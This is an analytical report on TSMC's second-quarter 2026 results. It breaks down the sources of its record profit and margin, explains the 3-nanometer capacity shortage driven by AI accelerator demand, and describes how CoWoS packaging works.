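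Many of these customers depend on the same buyers, which Wei's answer doesn't address. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom compete with one another, but all three rely heavily on a small group of cloud companies. A new accelerator designer makes TSMC less dependent on Nvidia, but if it sells to the same cloud companies, TSMC is just as exposed to a cut in their spending. Phones once offset more of this risk, but HPC now brings in three times as much revenue as phones.

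## How the revenue became a record profit

TSMC earned net income of NT$706.56 billion, or about $22.4 billion, on revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Net income grew 77.4 percent from a year earlier, while revenue grew only 36.0 percent. Profit grew faster mainly because manufacturing costs rose just 6.1 percent. A one-time gain on shares in another chipmaker also helped, and without it earnings per share would have grown about 63 percent.

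### From revenue to net income

The table follows the money from revenue down to profit, using TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| | Q2 2025 (NT$ billion) | Q2 2026 (NT$ billion) | Share of Q2 2026 revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 933.8 | 1,270.4 | 100% | +36.0% |
| Cost of making the goods | 386.4 | 410.1 | 32.3% | +6.1% |
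| Gross profit | 547.4 | 860.3 | 67.7% | +57.2% |
| Research, administration and marketing | 84.5 | 99.0 | 7.8% | +17.1% |
| Other operating income | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.4% | – |
| Operating profit | 463.4 | 766.6 | 60.3% | +65.4% |
| Interest, investment gains and other items | 29.6 | 95.8 | 7.5% | +224% |
| Profit before tax | 493.0 | 862.4 | 67.9% | +74.9% |
| Income tax | 95.5 | 155.6 | 12.3% | +62.9% |
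| Net income for TSMC's shareholders | 398.3 | 706.6 | 55.6% | +77.4% |

Revenue rose NT$336.6 billion from a year earlier, while manufacturing costs rose only NT$23.6 billion. TSMC therefore kept about 93 percent of the additional revenue as gross profit.

Operating expenses grew half as fast as revenue, so they fell from about 9 percent of revenue to 7.8 percent. About three-quarters of them were for research. Subtracting 7.8 from the gross margin of 67.7 percent leaves 59.9 percent, and other operating income makes up the remaining 0.4 points of the operating margin. That income may include insurance money, because during the quarter TSMC settled its claims from a 2024 earthquake.

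The gross margin was a record for the second consecutive quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 2Q26 Net Income Soars 77% YoY to NT$706.6B Record* (2026), and slightly above TSMC's guidance of 65.5 to 67.5 percent. The operating margin beat its guidance by more, finishing 1.8 points above the top of the range, mainly because expenses took a smaller share of revenue than the guidance implied.

Outside its operations, TSMC earned NT$30.0 billion in interest on its cash and bonds and paid NT$3.1 billion in interest and other finance costs. Most of the other NT$69 billion in non-operating income came from the share gain.

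Tax was 18.0 percent of profit. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Huang had forecast about 20 percent, because in the second quarter TSMC records a tax on profits it has not paid out to shareholders. The actual rate was lower because the share gain added little tax and TSMC reduced its tax for earlier years by NT$10.6 billion. Without those two items, the rate would have been about 20 percent.

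### The gain on Vanguard shares

Vanguard International Semiconductor is a smaller Taiwanese foundry that also supplies TSMC with interposers, the silicon layers that connect chips inside a package. On May 15, TSMC (2026) announced that it would sell up to 152 million Vanguard shares, reducing its stake from about 27 percent to 19 percent, to concentrate on its main business.

The sale produced a large profit because TSMC had recorded the stake in its accounts at far below its market price. Companies that have significant influence over another firm usually value their stake at what they paid, plus their share of its profits since then, minus dividends. TSMC therefore valued its Vanguard stake at NT$18.2 billion at the end of 2025, when its market value was NT$46.7 billion. After the sale, TSMC no longer had significant influence, so it also had to revalue the shares it kept at their market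 price and record the increase as profit.

TSMC received about NT$24.3 billion in cash and recorded a total gain of NT$63.2 billion. It kept about 70 percent of its shares, so roughly NT$44 billion of the gain was a change in the value of shares it still owned.

Those shares had gained another NT$20 billion in value by the end of June, but this did not add to net income, because TSMC now records changes in their price separately. It treats gains on some other shareholdings the same way. DIGITIMES reports that TSMC sold its last shares in the chip designer Arm in April, and the gain on that sale seems to have gone directly into retained earnings, the profits a company has accumulated.

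TSMC said the Vanguard gain accounted for NT$2.24 of its NT$27.25 in earnings per share. Without the gain, earnings per share would have been NT$25.01, about 63 percent more than the NT$15.36 of a year earlier. The increase from the first quarter would have been 13 percent, close to the 12.0 percent growth in revenue, instead of 23 percent.

The second quarter of 2025 also had unusual items, though they were much smaller. TSMC reduced its tax for earlier years by NT$14.2 billion that quarter, compared with NT$10.6 billion in 2026. Without the tax reductions and the Vanguard gain, net income grew about 66 percent. In the 2025 quarter, TSMC also made NT$11.1 billion on financial instruments, which include currency contracts, but lost NT$4.8 billion on exchange rates. Also excluding such gains and losses from both years raises the growth rate to about 68 percent.

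The 63 percent figure is therefore slightly low, if anything. Operating profit, which none of these items affects, grew 65.4 percent and is probably the best measure of how much more TSMC earned from making chips.

### How far profit exceeded forecasts

Analysts had expected net income of NT$632.6 billion, according to an LSEG estimate cited in *TSMC, 2분기 순익 32조원…5분기 연속 사상 최대* (Kwon, 2026). The reported figure was 11.7 percent higher, which Kwon attributes to AI demand from Nvidia and Apple. But without the Vanguard gain, worth about NT$58 billion after tax, net income would have been about NT$648.5 billion, only 2.5 percent above the estimate.

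This assumes that analysts had left the gain out of their forecasts. They could have included it, since TSMC announced the sale two months before its results. If all of them had done so, the whole 12 percent would have come from the rest of the business.

Most analysts probably left the Vanguard gain out of their net profit estimate of NT$632.6 billion. Suppose they expected revenue of NT$1,264 billion, a 20 percent tax rate, and the same interest and other income as in the first quarter. If their estimate included the gain, they were assuming an operating margin of about 54.5 percent, well below the bottom of TSMC's guidance. Without the gain, they were assuming about 60.3 percent, the margin TSMC achieved. A few analysts may still have counted some of the gain, so 2.5 percent is best treated as a low estimate.

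By this arithmetic, operating profit was only slightly higher than analysts expected, and the lower tax rate accounts for much of the remaining difference. According to S&P Global, earnings exceeded forecasts mainly because of volume, while average wafer prices were lower than expected.

### Why the gross margin rose by nine points

Chang (2026), in *TSMC Q2 net profit hits high as gross margin beats estimate*, reports that the gross margin was 9.1 percentage points higher than a year earlier. TSMC names six factors that determine its profitability:

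- developing new technology and bringing it into production
- pricing
- capacity utilization, meaning how fully it uses its plants
- cost reduction
- technology mix, meaning the share of sales from each node
- the exchange rate

TSMC does not publish how much each factor contributed, but dividing revenue and costs by wafer shipments gives a rough estimate. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue per wafer rose about 17 percent in New Taiwan dollars, from NT$251,000 to NT$293,000. The manufacturing cost per wafer fell 9 percent, from about NT$104,000 to NT$95,000. The higher revenue per wafer accounts for roughly three-fifths of the rise in gross margin, and the lower cost for the rest.

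The cost per wafer falls when a plant is fuller because many of the plant's costs are fixed. Suppose a plant costs $300 million a quarter to own and run, uses $2,000 of materials per wafer and sells each wafer for $10,000 (all invented figures). Its gross margin is 42.5 percent if it makes 80,000 wafers and 50 percent if it makes 100,000, even though the price and materials cost per wafer are the same.

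Depreciation is the largest of these fixed costs. TSMC recorded NT$183.8 billion in manufacturing depreciation, 4.6 percent more than a year earlier, while it shipped 16.6 percent more wafers, so depreciation per wafer fell by about 10 percent. Much of TSMC's equipment is also old enough to add little or no depreciation. By the end of 2025, the company had written off 77 percent of the original cost of its machinery.

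Employee costs in manufacturing rose 33 percent, almost as fast as revenue, partly because TSMC pays bonuses linked to profit. Those bonuses rose from NT$23.9 billion to NT$36.0 billion across the company.

Part of the fall in cost per wafer may be temporary. TSMC records the cost of unsold wafers as inventory and counts it as an expense only when it sells them. The value of unfinished wafers and other work in progress rose from NT$188.0 billion to NT$283.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of the cost of starting 2-nanometer production had therefore not yet reduced the gross margin.

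A better technology mix may not explain the rise, even though sales of 3-nanometer wafers grew 71 percent over the year. Each of these wafers brought in more revenue but also cost more to make. In April, TSMC did not expect the 3-nanometer node to reach the company's average gross margin until the second half of 2026. Selling more of its wafers would have held the average margin back, unless the node's own margin was improving at the same time.

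Higher prices probably contributed, though it is hard to say how much. The gross margin rose from 62.3 percent to 66.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. According to MacroMicro, TSMC's price increases for advanced nodes had taken effect by then. Huang attributed the higher margin mainly to cost improvements, fuller plants and the exchange rate, and didn't mention prices. The margin rose another 1.5 points in the second quarter, and TSMC again cited cost improvements and slightly fuller plants, partly offset by its overseas factories.

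### The effect of the exchange rate

About 75 percent of TSMC's manufacturing costs are in New Taiwan dollars, so when that currency strengthens against the US dollar, each US dollar of sales covers less of them. In July 2025 TSMC estimated that every 1 percent rise in the currency lowers its gross margin by about 0.4 percentage points.

The New Taiwan dollar was about 1.8 percent weaker in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which by TSMC's estimate added about 0.7 percentage points to its gross margin. That is less than a tenth of the margin's total increase.

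The true effect may have been even smaller, because TSMC's margin is less sensitive to the currency when costs are a smaller share of revenue. In the second quarter of 2025, manufacturing costs were 41.4 percent of revenue, and about three-quarters of those costs, or 31 percent of revenue, were in New Taiwan dollars. A 1 percent change in the currency would therefore move the margin by about 0.3 points. By 2026, costs had fallen to 32.3 percent of revenue, which reduces the effect to about 0.24 points.

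### Why new nodes and overseas factories lower the margin

A new node is expensive at first because depreciation on the equipment begins while the plant is still making few wafers, and a larger share of the chips usually has defects. TSMC calls the resulting drop in its average margin "dilution." For example, if a company earns a 70 percent gross margin on nine-tenths of its revenue and 35 percent on the tenth that comes from a new node, its overall margin is 66.5 percent. The new node lowers the margin by 3.5 points even though it makes a profit.

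That is close to the effect TSMC expected from its 2-nanometer node, which it said in July would lower the gross margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of 2026. This was the main reason it forecast a lower margin for the third quarter. In April, TSMC had put the effect at 2 to 3 points for the full year. The July figure covers only the second half, when TSMC expected to earn about 56 percent of its annual revenue, so it is equivalent to roughly 2 points over the full year, near the bottom of the April range.

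The effect can last for years. TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometer chips in late 2022, so the node was set to take more than three and a half years to reach the average margin. The average had also risen, which made it harder to reach. Haas Liu of Bank of America pointed out on the April call that some 3-nanometer equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027. Huang gave no forecast for the node, but said that earlier nodes generally had very high gross margins at that stage.

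Overseas factories are a longer-lasting burden because they cost more to run than those in Taiwan and, being smaller, spread their fixed costs over fewer wafers. TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 points later as they make up more of its production. They reduced it by slightly more than 1 point in the second quarter of 2025, when the first Arizona factory began to hurt results. In October, according to AlphaSense, TSMC was still citing both 2-nanometer production and overseas factories as reasons for lower margins.

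The Arizona business is nevertheless profitable. In the first half of 2026, it sold NT$84.0 billion of goods to its parent company and made NT$36.1 billion in net income, according to TSMC. That is about 43 percent of sales, compared with about 51 percent for TSMC as a whole, excluding the Vanguard gain. The Arizona figure is only a rough guide to the plant's costs, since TSMC sets the prices it pays its own subsidiary and US government support reduces construction costs.

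### Why TSMC does not charge much more

On the July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested TSMC had room to raise prices. He said some memory makers had become more profitable than TSMC, even though leading-edge foundries face fewer competitors. Wei joked that he was jealous of one memory company's 86 percent gross margin and would be happy with 68 percent, almost exactly what TSMC had just reported.

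To reach 86 percent with the same costs and sales volume, TSMC would have had to charge 2.3 times as much, and its customers would have paid about $52 billion more in the quarter. Wei said customers could not survive sudden four- or fivefold price increases. He wanted TSMC to earn enough to keep expanding without driving customers out of the market.

His answer doesn't rule out smaller increases. A 10 percent rise in all of TSMC's prices would lift the gross margin from 67.7 percent to about 70.7 percent, offsetting most of the expected effect of 2-nanometer production. Many customers could probably afford that, and TSMC already raised prices in early 2026.

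TSMC also has commercial reasons to limit price increases. Memory chips from different makers are often interchangeable, so buyers can switch suppliers when prices fall, and sellers have a strong incentive to charge as much as they can during a shortage. TSMC's customers can't switch as quickly, which gives it more power over prices in the short term. But a steep increase would encourage them to plan their next products with Intel or Samsung, and TSMC might not lose those sales until years later.

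TSMC's second-quarter gross margin was almost 12 points above its long-term target, so it could fall and still meet the target. In April the company said it was aiming for 56 percent or higher over the whole business cycle, up from the 53 percent or higher it had given in July 2025. Asked whether high profits elsewhere in the AI supply chain would change the target, Huang said TSMC reviewed its plans continually and would announce any change.

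## Why TSMC cannot make enough of its most advanced chips

AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer node faster than TSMC could expand it. A new factory takes three to five years to reach full output, so the capacity available in 2026 depends largely on decisions TSMC made between 2021 and 2023. It made most of them before it was clear how many chips AI would need. TSMC has found ways to get more wafers from its existing plants, but demand has kept rising.

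### Why so many chips need the same node

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for SemiAnalysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), describes how the main accelerator designers moved to the 3-nanometer process (N3) at almost the same time. N3E and N3P in the table are versions of N3.

| Designer | Accelerator | Process | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU v7 | N3E | In production in 2025, with much higher volume in 2026 |
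| AMD | MI350X, then parts of the MI400 | N3 | MI350X on the node before 2026 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | N3P | First wafers in early 2026, most output in the second half |
| Nvidia | Rubin | N3P | Production growing during 2026 |
| Meta | MTIA | N3 | Much lower volume than the others |

Accelerators are only part of the demand, because Nvidia's new Vera CPU and the switches that connect its GPUs also use N3P. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI accelerators, their CPUs and their networking chips would take just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Even if output grew by a quarter in 2027, the number of wafers left for other chips would fall by more than half. Some phone chips would be moving to 2-nanometer by then anyway, but the shortage is probably hastening the move.

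Wei said on TSMC's April call that the company does not usually add capacity to a node once it has reached its target. Demand from accelerators came about three years after demand from phones, when TSMC would normally have been investing in the next node.

AI agents increase demand for both accelerators and CPUs. An agent works in many steps, so the model processes far more text than it would to answer a single question, which requires more accelerators. The programs the agent runs need CPUs, and Chiam and colleagues expected the number of CPUs per GPU to rise gradually for this reason. In July, Wei said that almost all CPU designers were TSMC's customers, whichever of the three main chip architectures they used. TSMC therefore benefits whichever designs sell best, but it has to supply wafers for all of them.

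Some evidence for this demand comes from the GPU rental market rather than chip companies' order books. When SemiAnalysis asked smaller cloud companies for spare groups of GPUs in early 2026, it found that customers had already reserved everything. Rental prices were still rising even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. If customers were only ordering extra new chips as a precaution, that would not raise rents on old ones.

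### Why more money does not help within a year

Chip factories need cleanrooms, large halls with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC cannot install a machine without cleanroom space to put it in. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that TSMC lacked the cleanroom space to start more 3-nanometer wafers. They expected the shortage to last another two years.

Wei told analysts in April that it takes two to three years to build a factory and another one to two years to bring it to full production. In the second stage, engineers install the machines, run test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. Customers also have to approve chips from the new plant.

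TSMC's second Arizona factory is expected to need at least 15 months after construction to start volume production, and longer to reach full output. Construction was complete by April 2026. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that machines would start moving in during the fourth quarter. In October, TSMC said it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

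Some of TSMC's other dates look too soon for Wei's timetable. In April it announced a 3-nanometer factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that would start volume production in the first half of 2027. In October it added another there, to start in the first half of 2028. TSMC probably had buildings planned or under way and assigned them to 3-nanometer, as it did with its second factory in Japan. This is quicker than starting from bare land, but 3-nanometer has to compete for space with 2-nanometer, TSMC's newest node, which gets priority for land in Taiwan. TSMC is also closing two old plants that use smaller wafers, partly to free space for newer nodes.

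Once a building is ready, TSMC needs machines to fill it, and the scarcest are probably those for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which project the finest patterns onto the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026), ASML indicated in October that its planned supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. It had started 2026 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders.

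TSMC's account of its machine supply changed during the year. In July, Huang said he did not foresee any bottlenecks in the company's expansion, but by October he was describing equipment supply as tight. *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that on December 4, at the groundbreaking for another Arizona factory, Wei told customers that TSMC had no extra wafers and jokingly blamed the toolmakers' chief executives, who were in the room. ASML's forecast supports Wei, although it suits him to blame his suppliers. The change also makes sense if cleanrooms were the tighter limit in early 2026 and machines became a bigger problem as more buildings neared completion.

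Extra money has little immediate effect. When TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July, Wei cited rising demand first and higher tool prices second, so part of the increase pays more for the same machines. A building started in July would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. The Arizona factory that TSMC began in December had no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

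Earlier spending would have helped more. Chiam and colleagues note that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital expenditure did not pass its previous peak until 2025. They conclude that TSMC was unprepared for the demand. This is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, TSMC had to consider that a half-empty factory would cost it billions if the boom faded.

### How large the shortage is

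On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought everyone listening assumed that demand for 3-nanometer and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above what TSMC could supply. He asked whether the gap was actually much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

If demand is 30 to 50 percent above supply, TSMC can meet only about 67 to 77 percent of it. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) reports that TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometer wafers a month in the second quarter. At that capacity, Sanders' range would mean a shortfall of roughly 50,000 to 90,000 wafers a month on that node alone.

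TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) cites a newspaper report that monthly capacity would rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. That increase of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month would barely cover the low estimate of the gap even if demand stopped growing, and TSMC had already added much of that capacity by the time Sanders asked his question.

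Wei had given a much higher figure in November 2025, when he said at an industry awards ceremony that TSMC's capacity was about "3-times short", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025). He didn't say which nodes. If he meant that customers wanted three times as many wafers as TSMC could make, the gap was far above Sanders' range.

Customers' requests probably overstate demand, however. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." For example, two chip designers may both expect to win the same cloud company's next order, and each ask TSMC for enough wafers to fill it. Adding up their requests counts that order twice. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, but does not publish it.

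The independent estimates from 2026 measure how full TSMC is, rather than how many orders it can't meet:

- TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) described 3-nanometer capacity in January as fully booked through 2026 and 2027.
- Chiam and colleagues expected 3-nanometer plants to run at more than 100 percent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.
- Qasim and Tyagi (2026), in *TSMC postQ*, put utilization across all TSMC's plants at 96.6 percent in the second quarter, about four points higher than analysts had expected.

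These figures confirm a shortage but don't show its size, because a plant can be full whether demand exceeds supply by 5 percent or 200 percent. Sanders' range is still the most useful guide to the size, though it is an assumption among investors, and Wei's reply suggests it may be too low.

In October, Wei said that the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC also said that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*).

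TSMC's earlier capacity plans help explain the shortage. Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs said in July that TSMC had shown combined 3- and 5-nanometer capacity growing about 25 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, while it forecast that accelerator revenue would grow more than 50 percent a year. Revenue can grow faster than wafer output if TSMC earns more per wafer, but the difference here is large. Wei told Yu that TSMC had since expanded its capacity plans, but he didn't say by how much. In October, he said that 2-nanometer capacity would more than double in 2027, which should relieve some pressure on 3-nanometer capacity.

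### How TSMC gets more wafers from existing plants

TSMC's quickest way to make more 3-nanometer wafers is to convert 5-nanometer equipment. Many of the machines can work on either node, so this needs little new cleanroom space. But every conversion reduces 5-nanometer output, and Nvidia still needs that process family for Blackwell, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. Converted machines will also usually produce fewer wafers than before, because a 3-nanometer wafer goes through more steps.

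TSMC also shares work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer plants. Some layers of a 3-nanometer chip have patterns coarse enough for older machines, so a 7-nanometer plant with spare capacity can process them and leave the newer plant free for the difficult layers. The 7-nanometer node is a good candidate because its revenue fell in the second quarter.

The third method is to run each plant harder. A plant's rated capacity assumes a certain processing speed and a certain amount of downtime for repairs, so utilization can pass 100 percent if engineers shorten a step or get a machine back into service sooner. At 96.6 percent utilization, using all the idle capacity would add only about 3.5 percent more wafers.

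These methods have helped TSMC expand capacity before any of the newly announced factories opened. Based on the TrendForce and TechNode figures, 3-nanometer capacity rose by about a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures come from unnamed supply chain sources, and some of the increase probably came from new machines in existing buildings.

TSMC works with its customers to divide wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. This avoids waste, since a buyer with too few CPUs can't use extra GPUs, but it doesn't increase the total number of wafers.

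It is less clear how TSMC chooses between customers. Wei said in April that it does not "play favorites", but Chiam and colleagues say that AI companies were getting clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that supply chain sources said in September that Nvidia and Apple still had the most advanced capacity, and that Amazon had gained more 3-nanometer wafers as it completed more AI chip designs. Apple's position suggests that TSMC also considers a customer's size and how long they have worked together.

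Phone makers could release some wafers if their sales fell. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometer phone wafers planned for 2026 to accelerators would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. That is only six or seven Rubin GPUs per wafer, which seems low because a wafer fits about 60 chips of the largest size and each Rubin GPU uses two. Defects and the other chips in each system explain some of the difference, but the gain could well be greater than they estimated.

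So far, TSMC doesn't seem to have freed many wafers from phone chips. Its phone revenue fell only 4 percent in the second quarter, then rose 10 percent in the third. These figures cover every node, so they could hide a shift from 3- to 2-nanometer chips, but phone revenue hasn't fallen enough to free a quarter of the wafers.

TSMC could also reduce demand by charging more. In June, Wei told shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*). Eight days later, TechNode cited industry insiders who said TSMC was planning to raise 3-nanometer prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of the year. Such an increase might discourage some phone makers, but it would do little to reduce AI orders because the wafer is a small part of an accelerator's price.

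### Why customers cannot quickly switch to another foundry

A chip design is tied to the process it was made for. Engineers build it from small standard circuits whose size, speed and power use they know for one node. Samsung's and Intel's transistors differ from TSMC's in dimensions and behavior. A customer that switches can keep the overall plan of the chip, but its engineers have to redo the physical layout, check the timing of the signals, make test chips and fix whatever fails. The customer then has to reserve capacity and wait for production to grow.

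This work is why Wei estimates that it takes about five years to go from choosing a technology to volume production. In July, borrowing a customer's comparison, he said it was "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", where a shopper who dislikes one brand can try another store. Five years is probably about right for a customer starting on an unfamiliar node, but one that has already worked with Samsung or Intel could move sooner.

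Tesla is the clearest example of a customer trying to use another foundry. By March 2026, Samsung had won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, according to Chiam and colleagues, but Tesla was also preparing to produce both at TSMC. Designing for two foundries makes it easier to shift orders between them later, but requires doing much of the engineering twice. Chiam and colleagues also report that Samsung's foundry had entered Nvidia's data-center supply chain, which matters more for AI than the Tesla work because of Nvidia's size.

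Other reports are less definite. In January, TechInsights said that the shortage was forcing some major customers to consider Samsung and Intel. In June, however, Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm wafer supply for 175000 monthly units remains choked* cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that AI customers did not see Samsung as a better option. TSMC's share of the foundry market also rose between the second and third quarters of 2026. But market share is based on revenue, and a customer that chose Samsung in 2026 might not pay for large numbers of wafers until 2028 or later.

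The most ambitious attempt is TeraFab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX started. When Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked about it in April, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts". By his timetable, a factory started in 2026 would reach full production between 2029 and 2031, even if its owners already had a working process and experienced staff.

TeraFab is the boldest plan to make chips without TSMC, but in October Wei said that TSMC was discussing with TeraFab whether it could use some of the project's capacity. The two sides had not settled on an arrangement, though Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. An agreement would give TSMC a building it did not have to start itself and give TeraFab a proven process. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply chain sources took that month's call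 as a sign of TSMC's growing bargaining power.

### Whether wafers are the main bottleneck

*TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei as saying in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." But *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage fueling supply chain battle* (TechNode, 2026) cites a March DIGITIMES report that called TSMC's manufacturing capacity the industry's biggest bottleneck and said the shortage was disrupting several companies' product plans. Chiam and colleagues also said silicon had replaced packaging and electric power as the main limit, though they included memory as well as processors.

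High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the next tightest constraint after TSMC's wafers. Chiam and colleagues say that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, and that HBM4, the next generation, will use nearly four times as much. Rubin also carries 50 percent more HBM than the original Blackwell. Together, these changes mean that each Rubin GPU needs about twice as much memory wafer capacity as an original Blackwell. Even if TSMC could supply enough wafers for another 700,000 Rubin GPUs, Nvidia would have trouble finding the memory for them.

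Memory makers also have less reason to make HBM than they used to, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it can be just as profitable or more so. Customers may have to pay more for HBM to persuade them to switch production to it. Memory makers' profit margins are higher than TSMC's, but this doesn't prove that memory is scarcer than TSMC's wafers, because TSMC deliberately holds its prices down.

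Electric power and data-center construction are harder to judge as limits. If they were the tighter limit, finished accelerators would be sitting in warehouses. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips would not sit unused. By October, TSMC had sent teams to inspect construction and power supplies in the United States, and Wei said the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC said demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for power, construction and its customers' finances.

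TSMC has an interest in reporting strong demand, but it would be left with expensive idle factories if it overestimated it. HPC revenue rose another 22 percent in the third quarter, which partly supports TSMC's account, since customers were still buying more chips as TSMC made them. Some customers could have been stockpiling, and some data centers may well have been waiting for electricity, but there is little sign that power or construction was limiting TSMC's sales in 2026.

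Packaging is a stronger candidate for the main bottleneck. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing and saw little point in TSMC adding packaging capacity for wafers it could not make. By July, Wei said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

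## How CoWoS packaging works and why it is scarce

In a CoWoS package, the processor chips and memory sit on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that TSMC makes on round 300 mm wafers. Newer accelerators need larger interposers, so fewer fit on each wafer. Analysts expected TSMC's CoWoS capacity to grow by about 70 percent during 2026, but by their estimates, a complete switch from Nvidia's latest Blackwell chip to Rubin would use up all of that growth.

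### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay in memory while the model runs, and the processor reads them repeatedly to produce text. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, according to *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026).

HBM is fast mainly because it uses so many wires at once. Each stack of HBM4, the generation in Rubin, has 2,048 data wires, and Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia wanted each one to carry about 11 gigabits a second. Eight stacks would then deliver about 22.5 terabytes a second over 16,384 wires, enough to read their full 288 gigabytes in 13 milliseconds.

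An ordinary circuit board has no room for that many wires. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, according to the *Methodology* that the research group Epoch AI uses to estimate AI chip production. If a board's wires and the gaps between them are each 0.1 mm wide, about 55 wires fit along that edge, so one stack would need 38 layers of wiring for its data alone. Wires on a silicon interposer can be roughly a hundred times narrower, so a few layers are enough.

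A longer wire also takes more energy to drive and distorts the signal more. An accelerator moving 22.5 terabytes, or 180 trillion bits, a second would use 180 more watts for each additional picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit. Placing the memory a few millimeters from the processor limits this energy use.

### From interposer to finished package

CoWoS stands for Chip on Wafer on Substrate, which is the order of assembly. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls the process "chip-last", meaning that the company makes the interposer first and then attaches the chips.

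1. TSMC makes many interposers on one wafer. In the original version, each is a piece of silicon with wiring on top and copper-filled holes that carry power and signals down through it. AnandTech's *3DFabric* explains that TSMC often uses a process of about 65 nanometers for this, so interposers don't compete with AI chips for the newest equipment.
2. Machines place processor chips and HBM stacks face down on the interposers and solder them on through thousands of tiny metal bumps.
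3. Resin flows into the gaps between the bumps and fills the space around the chips. Once it hardens, machines grind the top flat, then thin the silicon from below until the copper in the holes is exposed.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate units.
5. Machines solder each unit to a substrate, a small board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's main circuit board. They also add parts that keep the package flat and carry away heat.
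6. Test machines check the finished package.

Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about eight weeks after packaging starts, with a range of six to ten weeks. The processor wafer takes three to four months before that, so an accelerator takes five to six months to make, even if it never waits for a free machine.

### Where packages fail and what a failure costs

A large interposer is more likely than a small one to contain a defect. Attaching the chips adds other risks because silicon, resin and the substrate expand by different amounts when heated. The package can bend and pull some of its bumps loose, and larger packages are harder to keep flat.

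Failures late in the process are expensive because TSMC can't simply remove the good parts and use them again. Epoch AI's model treats the processor chips and memory in a failed package as scrap. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, compared with $38.5 billion on processor chips and HBM. Each dollar of packaging work therefore puts about $4.60 of other components at risk.

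Adding chips to a package also adds attachments that can fail. If each attachment succeeded 99.8 percent of the time (an invented figure), about 98 percent of packages with ten chips and memory stacks would survive, but only 92 percent of packages with forty.

TSMC says its yields are above 98 percent for the largest packages it mass-produces, according to *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported the same figure after TSMC's technology forum in Hsinchu in May. If that figure is right, defects are no longer a major cause of the shortage, since perfect yields would increase output by only about 2 percent.

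### The S, R and L versions

CoWoS-S (S for silicon) uses a single piece of silicon for the whole interposer. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at once, called a field or reticle, so TSMC has to join several exposures precisely to make a larger piece. TSMC took about a decade to get from one field to 3.3, according to its 2024 annual report. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported that too many interposers failed at about three fields, and that TSMC planned to recommend CoWoS-L at that size. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, the company still offers the S version up to 3.3 fields and recommends R or L above that.

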